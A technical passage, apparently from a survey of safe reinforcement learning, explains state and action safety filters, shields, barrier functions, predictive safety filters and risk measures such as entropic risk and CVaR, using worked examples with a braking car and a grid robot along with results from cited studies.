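Another remedy, used in *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019), is to infer the risk of a newly discovered state from its similarity to states already known to be risky. The method needs some known risky states to start with, and it too assumes that similar states carry similar risk. Mitta and colleagues instead use the agent's observed transitions to estimate how likely it is to enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. This avoids the similarity assumption, but the agent must be able to tell which nearby states are unsafe.

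### The margin needed by a check on arrival

Even a perfect test of the present state can come too late. Suppose the filter uses the maximal safe set and checks the state every half second. The car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and passes the check, and the agent then accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next one. By then the car has covered 10.25 metres and is moving at 21 m/s. It needs 44.1 metres to stop but has only 39.75. The filter brakes fully when this check fails, but the car still hits the wall at 6.6 m/s.

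To prevent this, the safe set must include only states from which the car can still stop after any permitted action. If the time between checks is T and the agent can accelerate at up to a, the gap must be at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/10.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the stopping distance at the new speed. For this car the formula gives 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

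| Time between checks | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 54.35 m |
| 1 s | 69.4 m |

Checking more often therefore shrinks the margin. The margin also depends on how hard the fallback policy brakes. If that policy never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the half-second gap grows from 54.35 to 65.4 metres. The margin also excludes some useful actions. At 50 metres the car could safely coast for half a second, and a look-ahead check would allow this but not acceleration.

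In PI-SRL, a small σ makes large departures from the stored action rare but not impossible, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. The worst-case margin therefore stays as large as the car's controls allow.

The experiments confirm that this margin matters. In pole balancing, some of the first known states were close to failure. As the agent learned to keep the pole upright and the cart centred, its known states clustered around the centre. At the highest useful noise level, 126 of the 243 failures came in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. The helicopter's known states were far from the crash limits from the start, and crashes were rare throughout.

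A margin must also cover disturbances. García and Fernández built the parking car's memory with random steering errors of standard deviation 0.1. They then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and set σ to zero, so the agent was no longer exploring on purpose. The car repeatedly hit the wall, although the same memory had produced no collisions at low σ.

### Learning to recognise unsafe states

Later systems still hand control to a trusted policy, but they replace the list of cases with a learned warning. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a legged robot that switches from its learning policy to a recovery policy when it nears an unsafe state. The switch is meant to keep the robot from ever falling during training, whatever the learning policy does.

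Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a classifier to warn of dangerous states. An agent explored a 10-by-10 practice grid freely for 4,000 episodes while an obstacle moved up and down. They labelled a state dangerous if a collision followed within two steps. The classifier learned to predict this label from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between the two, so it could also work in grids it wasn't trained on.

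Two steps of warning provide the kind of margin described above, because many of the labelled states are still recoverable. When the classifier flagged a state, a predefined policy took over. It kept the agent still if the obstacle was approaching, or moved the agent out of the obstacle's path and had it wait there.

The share of episodes that ended in a collision fell in every comparison across three new 15-by-15 grids, each with 2,000 training episodes and 20 runs. Q-learning and SARSA are standard learning algorithms.

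| Grid | Q-learning, no filter | Q-learning, filter | SARSA, no filter | SARSA, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents also reached their goal more often with the filter, but part of the gain may come from the fallback policy's extra action, as only it could stand still. The classifier was right 92% of the time, and Entezami and colleagues accept that its errors make it unsuitable as the only protection in medicine. The practice grid also has to behave like the real one, which is hard to arrange outside a simulation.

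### Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back

PI-SRL uses the same threshold, θ, to switch to the baseline policy when the agent crosses the boundary and to return control once the agent is back inside. If the agent keeps heading for the boundary, control can therefore alternate between the two policies, and the agent regains control while it is still near the boundary. A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

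Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, tested a gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated drone. They first trained a safety policy and neural networks that estimate how many steps that policy would need to bring the system back to a calm state. To be cautious, they averaged the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. They then trained a second policy, the learner, to reach target positions. On the cart-pole, the safety policy took over when the estimate exceeded 70 steps and returned control only when the estimate for the learner's next action fell below 30.

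| Take over above / hand back below | Result on the cart-pole |
|---|---|
| 70 / 70 steps | Many failures, wide range of targets reached |
| 30 / 30 steps | No failures in any run, few targets reached |
| 70 / 30 steps | Best compromise |

On the drone, by contrast, equal thresholds were the safest, and a gap between them made the system much less stable. Designers therefore have to test the gap on each system.

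Nearby states also caused problems for the estimates of recovery time. The number of steps to safety is finite just inside the edge of the recoverable region and infinite just outside it. A neural network's output changes smoothly, so it tends to give unrecoverable states a finite recovery time too. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore added a second signal, the predicted closeness to a failure. This relies on a narrower assumption than PI-SRL's, namely that an unvisited state near a safe one is probably safe too if the safe one is far enough from any failure.

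The best variants made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps on the cart-pole and at most 7 in a million steps on the drone, and some runs had none. On the cart-pole, the filtered agent reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for an agent without a filter. The filter kept the cart away from some targets because they were too close to the limits of the track.

Every failure on the cart-pole with thresholds of 70 and 30 happened while the safety policy was in control, because it had taken over too late. The number of failures depended on which trained copy of the safety policy was used, ranging from none in three runs to more than 25. Before a typical failure, the networks' estimates differed sharply, which suggests that the safety policy had little experience of those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose switching earlier when the estimates differ this much.

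### Policy priors

A method from 2026 builds this kind of disagreement into the rule for switching. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, the prior, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learning policy act as long as

c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < b,

and otherwise hands control to the prior. Here c is the discounted cost so far in the episode, b is the budget for the whole episode, and t is the number of steps taken. Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a now and the prior acts from then on. (Because the rule looks at the proposed action, it is no longer purely a check on arrival.)

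The caution comes from a penalty for uncertainty. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state, and it raises Q where their predictions disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and the discounted estimate of future cost is 5. The total is 9, so the learner may act. In a less familiar state, disagreement between the networks might raise the estimate to 7 and the total to 11, and the prior would take over. Unfamiliarity triggers the fallback, as in PI-SRL, but SOOPER measures it by the disagreement between predictions, so the units of the state variables no longer determine which states count as unfamiliar.

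Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its expected-cost budget in every training episode. They assume that the prior meets the budget under every model that fits the initial knowledge, and that the predicted error ranges contain the truth. They also assume that the effects of small changes in state and action stay within known bounds. Smoothness is therefore still necessary, but it is now an explicit condition of the theorem. The guarantee covers only expected cost, and they leave constraints on particular states to future work.

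SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five simulated tasks in which the prior came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. The team also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a target while making 60 control decisions a second. Over five runs, the car's final reward was roughly twice the prior's, and it satisfied the safety constraint throughout training.

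### Covering most of a policy's trajectories with few states

A memory of visited states can become too large to search or inspect. PI-SRL deletes the least-used cases, but García and Fernández admit that this can erase valuable experience of unusual situations. Deleting cases can also leave a set that doesn't cover any complete run.

Suppose a policy makes 100 trips from a start to a goal. In 40 it passes through rooms A and B. In the other 60 it crosses a hall and then uses a different door each time. The four most-visited states are the start, the goal, the hall and one of the two rooms, but no trip stays within that set. The set made up of the start, the goal and both rooms also has four states, and it contains 40 whole trips.

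*Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) studies how to choose such a set, called a SafeZone. A set's escape probability is the chance that a random run of the policy visits any state outside the set. The goal is to find the smallest set whose escape probability is at most a given limit ρ. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard even for runs of only two steps, which means that no known method solves every large instance efficiently.

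Their approximate algorithm needs only sample runs:

1. Start with a set F that contains just the initial state.
2. Sample a run and count the states in it that F lacks. If there are n of them and n is at least 1, add them all with probability 1/n.
3. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from fresh runs. Stop when it is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

The probability 1/n favours runs that add few new states, and it also keeps F from growing much larger than necessary on average. Let F* be the smallest set that meets the limit, so at most a fraction ρ of all runs leave it, and let k be the number of states in F*. While the algorithm continues, and if its estimates are accurate, more than a fraction 2ρ of all runs leave F. So among the runs that would add states to F, at least as many stay inside F* as leave it. A run with n new states is added with probability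 1/n, so each such run contributes one new state on average. The algorithm therefore adds, on average, no more states from outside F* than from inside it. Since F* has k states, the expected size of F is at most 2k.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on a 30-by-30 grid, where a policy moved an agent right and then up while random drift sometimes pushed it down. A set of 250 of the 900 states covered more than 80% of the runs. When the set was limited to 60 states, choosing the most-visited ones gave a disconnected set that covered no runs, while the set their algorithm chose covered some.

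A SafeZone has two weaknesses as a safe set for a filter. With 80% coverage, up to one run in five would trigger the fallback even if the agent followed the original policy. The set also includes the states a policy usually visits, whether or not they are safe. If the policy regularly drives into a wall, the collision will be in its SafeZone, so designers have to establish that the policy is safe before they use its SafeZone as a standard.

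## Checking an action before it is taken and replacing it

With checks every half second, a filter that tests only the current state must keep a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 54.35 metres from the wall, because the agent might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the next check. A filter that predicts the result of each action can let the car get closer.

In the earlier case, the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. This would leave the car 4.35 metres less than it needs to stop, so the filter has to reject the proposal. Accelerating at a m/s² for the same half second leaves a gap of 40 − a/8 metres, and the car then needs (20 + a/2)²/10 metres to stop. Within the car's range of accelerations, the gap is large enough exactly when a is zero or negative, so the permitted actions run from full braking to holding speed.

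### Shields

If there are few enough states and actions, a program can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state and store the results in a table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought such tables, called shields, to reinforcement learning. The paper treats safety as a game in which the environment moves and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state, and the shield permits only actions after which the agent can still win.

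A shield can also enforce rules that involve time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". To check these rules, the shield combines the environment's state with that of an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been open. The model of the environment can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that could happen in the real environment.

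Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a toolkit called TempestPy, which stores a risk for every state and action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold δ.

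In the earlier example of the robot on six cells, suppose that after each move there is a 10% chance that a gust pushes the robot one cell towards the cliff.

| Cell | Step back | Stand still | Step towards the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 (ice) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 0.05, the robot has to step back from cell 3. With δ = 0.1, it may stand still there at every step, because the threshold limits the risk of each action but not the risk of a whole run. If it tries to stand still for ten steps, it ends up on the ice with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

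Pranger and Könighofer tested the toolkit in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With a shield at either δ = 0.01 or δ = 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In the other, an opponent patrolled the grid, and they set δ = 0 and computed the shield as if the opponent would always make the most dangerous move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

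TempestPy lists every state, so it works only for small state spaces. It generates the model for its own grid worlds, but the user has to write one for other tasks.

### Values, barriers and rollouts

A table can't list every state when states are continuous, but a safety value function can score an action by the margin it leaves. For the car, accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves a margin of −4.35 metres and holding speed leaves 0. A filter that requires a margin of at least 0 rejects the first action and permits the second. Designers who distrust their model can require a larger margin. If the filter requires 5 metres, the car has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more.

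Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, learn the values from experience, without a model. Their filter follows the rule:

take the agent's action a if Q(s, a) > ε, otherwise take the action with the highest Q.

Q(s, a) is the total safety reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. The reward is positive outside the failure set and grows with distance from it, while entering the set brings a large penalty. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty for late failures, so the penalty grows over time to offset this. With exact values, Q is negative in states where failure is unavoidable and positive in safe states, so a threshold of ε = 0 separates them. Learned values contain errors, so in practice ε has to be higher.

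One experiment tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crossed a forbidden circle. With ε at about 67, the car stayed safe in every test episode and averaged a return of 7.1. Without a filter, it averaged 46.4 but stayed safe in fewer than 2% of episodes. Two other methods that were always safe averaged 2.8 and −2.1.

The team also used the filter to stop a soft robotic limb from bending more than 30 degrees. Their limb simulator had a typical error of about 15 degrees, and they had to raise ε to 90. The limb then stayed within its limit, but the filter was very conservative. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold when the learned values are imperfect.

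A barrier function gives a test based on how fast the margin is shrinking. The condition from the earlier car example, v(1 + a/5) ≤ m/2, requires braking at 3.75 m/s² or more at 50 metres and 20 m/s. This is stricter than the test of the next state because it limits the rate at which the car uses up its margin to half the remaining margin per second. The condition applies to a single instant, so a filter that holds each action for half a second needs some extra margin.

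Designers without a value function or a barrier function can simulate the proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, and check whether the run ends in a known safe state. If the car accelerates for half a second and then brakes fully, the simulated run ends 4.35 metres past the wall. If it holds its speed for that half second instead, it stops exactly at the wall.

| Test | Needed in advance | Work for each decision |
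|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model and the risk of every action in every state | One table lookup |
| Value threshold | A computed or learned value function | One evaluation per action |
| Barrier condition | A function h and a model in which the action enters linearly | One inequality |
| Simulated rollout | A simulator, a fallback policy and a known safe set | One simulated run, or a bound on all possible runs if there are disturbances |

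### Correcting a rejected action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed 47 publications in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and sorted them by whether they correct actions through masking, replacement or projection.

Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the agent's policy π gives each action a probability, the masked policy is

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s) for permitted actions, and 0 for all others,

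where the sum runs over all permitted actions b. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.6, holds speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. If the mask removes acceleration, the car holds speed with probability 0.75 and brakes with probability 0.25. The filter must find a reasonably large set of permitted actions in every state, since an agent that can choose from only one or two has little to explore.

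Masking is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions down to fit the permitted range, but their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, the car's full range is −5 to +2 m/s², centred at −1.5. The permitted range is −5 to 0, but the largest part of it with the same centre is −3 to 0. The agent could therefore no longer brake harder than 3 m/s².

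Replacement lets the agent choose freely and substitutes another action if the choice fails the test:

executed action = a if a passes the test, and ψ(s) otherwise.

ψ(s) can be the fallback policy's action or a random permitted action. With the fallback policy, the filter needs to know only one safe action, so this may be the only practical option when decisions have to be fast. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action.

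Projection takes the permitted action nearest to the agent's choice:

executed action = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − a‖.

This requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist if the options are, say, "brake" and "turn left".

Projection makes the car hold its speed, while switching to the fallback policy makes it brake fully. Half a second later, the results are:

| Action | Gap left | Speed | Gap needed | Margin |
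|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² (proposed) | 39.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | −4.35 m |
| Hold speed (projection) | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 0 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² (fallback) | 40.6 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 10 m |

Projection interferes less at first but uses up the whole margin in one step. From then on the car has to brake fully until it touches the wall, and if it can brake at only 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 40.8 metres to stop and crashes. The fallback keeps the 10-metre margin but slows the car more than necessary. If the agent keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter brakes for three half-second steps, down to 12.5 m/s, before it accepts the proposal, so the car alternates between hard braking and acceleration.

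### Computing the nearest action

Projection can be very fast. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced it to a few arithmetic operations. They describe safety by a measured signal c that must not exceed a limit C, and a neural network predicts how strongly the action affects it:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

If no more than one such limit matters at a time, the nearest permitted action is

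a* = a − λg, with λ = max{0, (g · a + c(s) − C) / (g · g)}.

For the car, let c be minus the margin and C be 0, and measure the action from full braking at 0, so that holding speed is 5 and the proposed acceleration is 7. The margin is now 10 metres, so c(s) = −10. Each unit of acceleration reduces the margin by about 2 metres over the next half second, so g = 2. This gives λ = (14 − 10)/4 = 1 and a* = 7 − 2 = 5, which means holding speed.

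Dalal and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and their agents then learned several simulated tasks without a violation. However, the method predicts only one step ahead. If the signal were the gap to the wall instead of the stopping margin, the filter would let the car accelerate 50 metres from the wall because 39.75 metres would still be left. Dalal and colleagues restrict the method to systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough to stay safe, and they leave some slack in their limits for inertia.

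Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, combine projection with a value threshold and allow for an uncertain model. Their filter picks the action nearest to the agent's proposed action after which a backup policy's expected future cost stays below a limit under every plausible model. The guarantee holds with high probability for a finite number of steps. They explain that it can't generally cover an unlimited number, because unbounded noise can eventually carry a system out of any bounded safe set.

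### Comparisons of the three corrections

Krasowski and colleagues also ran an early benchmark of all three corrections. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All the filters used the same controlled-invariant set. No filtered agent violated the safety rules, while the unfiltered agents still violated them after training had converged.

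Replacing forbidden actions with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward, and the filter intervened less often than it did with projection. This may be because projection maps every forbidden action to the edge of the permitted range, so the agent tries actions at the edge too often, while random replacement draws from the whole range.

Other comparisons in the survey have mixed results. One study of an energy system found that a fallback controller worked better than random replacement. Another, on driving, found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection, while a third found masking worse, perhaps because the agent had only three actions to choose from. Fisac and colleagues argued that moving away from danger works better than projection when the environment is uncertain, which is consistent with the example of the car with slightly weak brakes.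 The best correction evidently depends on the task, and two small simulations aren't enough to rank the methods in general.

It also matters whether the agent trained with the filter. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that learned with masking from the start to agents that received a filter only after training. The first group did better because the second had learned strategies that the filter kept interrupting.

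### Predictive safety filters

A simulated rollout follows the proposed action with one fixed policy, so it rejects actions that only a different manoeuvre could make safe. A predictive safety filter searches for a suitable manoeuvre. At each step it solves the problem

minimise ‖a − u₀‖² over the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to three conditions: every predicted state lies in the constraint set, every planned action is within the agent's limits, and the last state lies in a terminal set. The terminal set is a region in which a known controller can keep the agent indefinitely, and N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The filter carries out u₀, observes the new state and solves the problem again. If some acceptable plan starts with the agent's own action a, that action passes unchanged.

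The horizon and the terminal set together determine how strict the filter is. Suppose the terminal set contains only states in which the car is parked in front of the wall. From 20 m/s, the car needs eight half-second steps of full braking to stop.

| Horizon | Nearest permitted action at 50 m and 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 7 steps | None, because the car can't stop in time |
| 8 steps | Full braking |
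| 9 steps or more | Holding speed |

A seven-step plan fails at any distance from the wall, but a larger terminal set fixes this without a longer horizon. If the set also includes every state at up to 10 m/s from which the car can still stop, a five-step plan is enough. The car holds its speed for one step and then brakes for four.

If the model is correct, a filter that has found one plan will have a plan at every later step, because it can reuse the rest of the old plan and add a step from the terminal set's controller.

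### UPSi and its growing terminal set

Most predictive filters rely on physical equations or on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that scales poorly to large datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that instead uses an ensemble of five neural networks. The learning algorithm already uses the same networks to predict the effects of actions.

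Learned models create a particular danger here. A program that searches for a plan that looks safe may find one in a region where the networks are wrong. UPSi therefore requires the networks to agree along the plan. For a system with one state variable, the condition is

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ.

The noise variance is the networks' estimate of the system's own randomness, and the disagreement variance measures how far their predictions differ. If these are 9 and 1, the ratio of noise variance to total variance is 0.9. If the disagreement variance rises to 9, the ratio falls to 0.5, and a threshold of ξ = 0.9 rules out the plan. For several variables, UPSi uses an average.

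UPSi also predicts a set of possible states at each step, an ellipsoid around the expected path. The ellipsoid starts as a single point and expands to allow for noise and for errors in the calculation. Each ellipsoid has to lie entirely within the constraint set, and the last one also has to fit inside the terminal set. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded, that there are limits on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change, and that wherever the networks' predictions agree, they are unbiased and don't underestimate the noise. In 100,000 simulated runs of a cart-pole, the states stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids.

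The first terminal set comes from a simple controller that can keep the system near its starting position. Data from this controller also trains the first networks. After each episode, UPSi enlarges the set:

new terminal set = old terminal set ∪ all ellipsoids from successful plans.

Every added state has a verified path into the old set, so the agent can still return to safety from anywhere in the new set. For the car, a set that begins with parked states would gradually grow to include states at low and then higher speeds, and plans of the same length could start from higher speeds.

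This union soon becomes too complicated for the planning program, so Frauenknecht and colleagues keep only the starting points of successful plans, discard outliers and points from just before an episode broke off, and enclose the rest in a simple convex shape. This shape can include states that lie between these points but have no verified path to safety. They acknowledge that designers have to check by hand whether the shape is cautious enough.

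UPSi was compared with XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that also uses neural networks but has no agreement condition. Each filter ran with eight random seeds on three simulated tasks.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| UPSi's horizon | 10 steps | 15 steps | 9 steps |
| Training steps with no plan found, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no plan found, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
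| UPSi's average planning time per step, across seeds | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi's agents violated fewer constraints during training than XMPSC's, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as unfiltered agents. UPSi also intervened more often. In evaluation it changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, compared with at most 39% for XMPSC. Many of these changes may have been tiny, since the filter always picks the closest action it can to the one the agent proposed.

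These results are encouraging about safety during training, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them, because Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the ellipsoids for the experiments, checked agreement only along the centre of the predicted path and let plans break constraints at a heavy penalty. They sized the drone's ellipsoids to hold only 40% of the outcomes the networks predicted, compared with 95% for the cart-pole. The method is also too slow for a real drone, which can't wait ten seconds for each decision. Only the pendulum ran fast enough for real-time control, at up to 25 decisions per second.

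### How far ahead to look

A filter can keep an agent safe but stop it from finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) examines this problem in small grid worlds that changed after training. The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for N steps beyond the next one. If it doesn't, the program simulates many moves nearby with the shield on, updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values and chooses an action from that copy. The shield then checks the chosen action again, so the agent stays safe even when N = 0.

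In one world, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. A basic shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" left it standing in front of them forever. With N = 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps, but with N = 1 it found a way around the obstacles.

In the other world, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The basic shield did best there because the agent waited at the gate until it opened. If the gate had stayed closed longer, a detour would have been quicker.

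| Method | Path length, obstacles | Path length, gate | Time per step, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without a shield | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.72 s |
| Stop-only shield | never arrives | 1.000 | never arrives |
| N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 | never arrives |
| N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.15 s |
| N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.76 s |

The path lengths are multiples of the shortest possible route's length, averaged over several starting positions. The predictive shield's paths were slightly too long partly because the agent made occasional random moves, which Jin and colleagues included so that it could escape loops.

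One extra step of prediction was enough here because the grids had at most 49 cells and the obstacles stood still. Moving obstacles are much harder to plan around. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, so a filter that allowed for all of them would block more than half of a 49-cell grid.

### When no action passes the test

If the safe set is controlled-invariant and the model is correct, at least one action always passes. In practice, an unexpectedly strong disturbance can push the agent out of the set, or the planning program may fail to find a plan that exists.

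UPSi then continues with the last plan it found. That plan has N − 1 actions left, which is eight steps on the drone. If the filter has no new plan by then, it passes the agent's actions through unchecked. The original controller can't take over instead, because it may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

In traffic, other drivers can cause collisions that no action by the car would prevent. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often adopt a weaker standard that doesn't count these collisions as violations.

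When no action meets the risk threshold, TempestPy permits those with the lowest risk. This helps if some actions are less likely to fail than others, but not if failure is certain. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, every action has a risk of 1, so the shield permits them all. Yet the car would hit the wall at 10 m/s if it braked fully straight away, and at 15.6 m/s if it first accelerated at 2 m/s² for half a second. A filter that uses the stopping margin would brake, because that leaves a margin of −10 metres instead of −24.35.

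## Adding a measure of risk to the safe-set check

Because of gusts, slippery patches and model errors, one action can lead to many next states. Some may lie inside the safe set and others outside it, so a membership test no longer gives a single yes or no for the action. The filter needs a rule for which distributions of next states to accept.

If a safety filter accepts an action only when every possible outcome is inside the safe set, it may reject every action, because noise often has no upper limit.

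Testing only the average outcome is too lenient. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) calls this criterion safety in expectation. Suppose an action leaves the car with an average stopping margin of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The action passes the test, but if the noise is normally distributed, the margin is below zero 42% of the time.

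Esmaeili and colleagues prefer safety in probability, which requires the next state to be in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. This is stricter, but it doesn't account for how bad the outcomes outside the set are. An action with a 5% chance of leaving the car 10 centimetres short of stopping distance counts the same as one with a 5% chance of leaving it 20 metres short. Like a shield's threshold, it limits the risk of each step but not of a whole run.

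A risk measure summarizes the possible outcomes as one number, giving bad outcomes more weight than the average does. A filter can then require this number, instead of the average, to fall within the safe set's boundary.

### Two measures of risk

The entropic risk of an uncertain cost C, also called exponential risk, is

R_β[C] = (1/β) · log E[exp(βC)],

where E stands for the average over all outcomes, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. Because the exponential function grows so fast, large costs dominate the average.

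Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst chosen fraction of cases. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used it by averaging the worst 10% of predicted recovery times.

Suppose a risky manoeuvre causes no damage nine times out of ten and 10 units of damage otherwise, while a steady manoeuvre always causes 2 units.

| Measure | Risky manoeuvre | Steady manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
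| Average | 1 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 7.70 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 2 |

For β = 1, the entropic risk is log(0.9 · e⁰ + 0.1 · e¹⁰) = log 2,203.5 = 7.70. As β approaches zero, entropic risk approaches the average cost of 1, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case of 10. For a normally distributed cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + βσ²/2, so a larger β puts more weight on the variance.

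The worst 20% of cases consist of the 10% with 10 units of damage and another 10% with none, so the CVaR is 5. CVaR depends only on outcomes within the chosen fraction, whereas entropic risk depends on all outcomes.

When the uncertain quantity is a margin, low values are bad, and CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction of values, such as the lowest 5%. If that average is zero or more, the margin is negative in at most 5% of cases. If it were negative in more than 5%, the lowest 5% would all be negative, and so would their average.

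### A barrier made from expected future cost

In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) built a filter based on entropic risk. They took the term "inhibitory control" from psychology, where it means suppressing a habitual response in favour of a more suitable one.

Their designer chooses a cost c that is at least some positive number in every failure state. A backup policy then has the value

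V(x) = E[c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …],

which is the discounted cost it can expect from state x = x₀. Next the designer picks a threshold ξ low enough that V is above ξ in every failure state. The barrier function is

h(x) = ξ − V(x),

and the safe set contains the states where h is zero or more.

In the example of the robot on six cells, let the cost be 1 at the bottom of the cliff and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The robot stays at the bottom forever once it falls. As before, there is a 10% chance after each move that a gust pushes the robot one cell towards the cliff. The backup policy steps away from the cliff whenever it can. With ξ = 5, the values are:

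| Cell | 1, 2, 3 | 4 (ice) | 5 (ice) | 6 (cliff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 8.19 | 9 | 10 |
| h | 5 | −3.19 | −4 | −5 |

The ice itself has zero cost, but V is high there because it includes the cost of the fall that follows. The barrier therefore excludes states that will lead to failure as well as the failures themselves.

Reinforcement learning can produce both the backup policy and V, since minimising expected future cost is the standard problem it solves. The true dynamics can be unknown, as long as the designers have a probability distribution over the possible models. V is then an average over both the noise and the uncertainty about the model.

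### The condition on the next state

A later version by Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, permits an action if the next state x⁺ satisfies

−R_β[−h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x) + ε,

with α between 0 and 1 and ε positive. The left side is a cautious estimate of the next barrier value, below its average whenever the outcome is uncertain. The 2023 filter corresponds to α = 0. Both filters execute the permitted action nearest to the agent's choice.

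Suppose the robot is in cell 3, with α = 0 and ε = 0.5. If it stands still, h(x⁺) is 5 with probability 0.9 and −3.19 with probability 0.1. The average is 4.18, but the cautious estimate is 3.81 for β = 0.1 and −0.89 for β = 1. The filter therefore permits standing still when β = 0.1 but not when β = 1. If the robot steps back, it lands in cell 2 or 3, where h is 5, so the action passes for every β.

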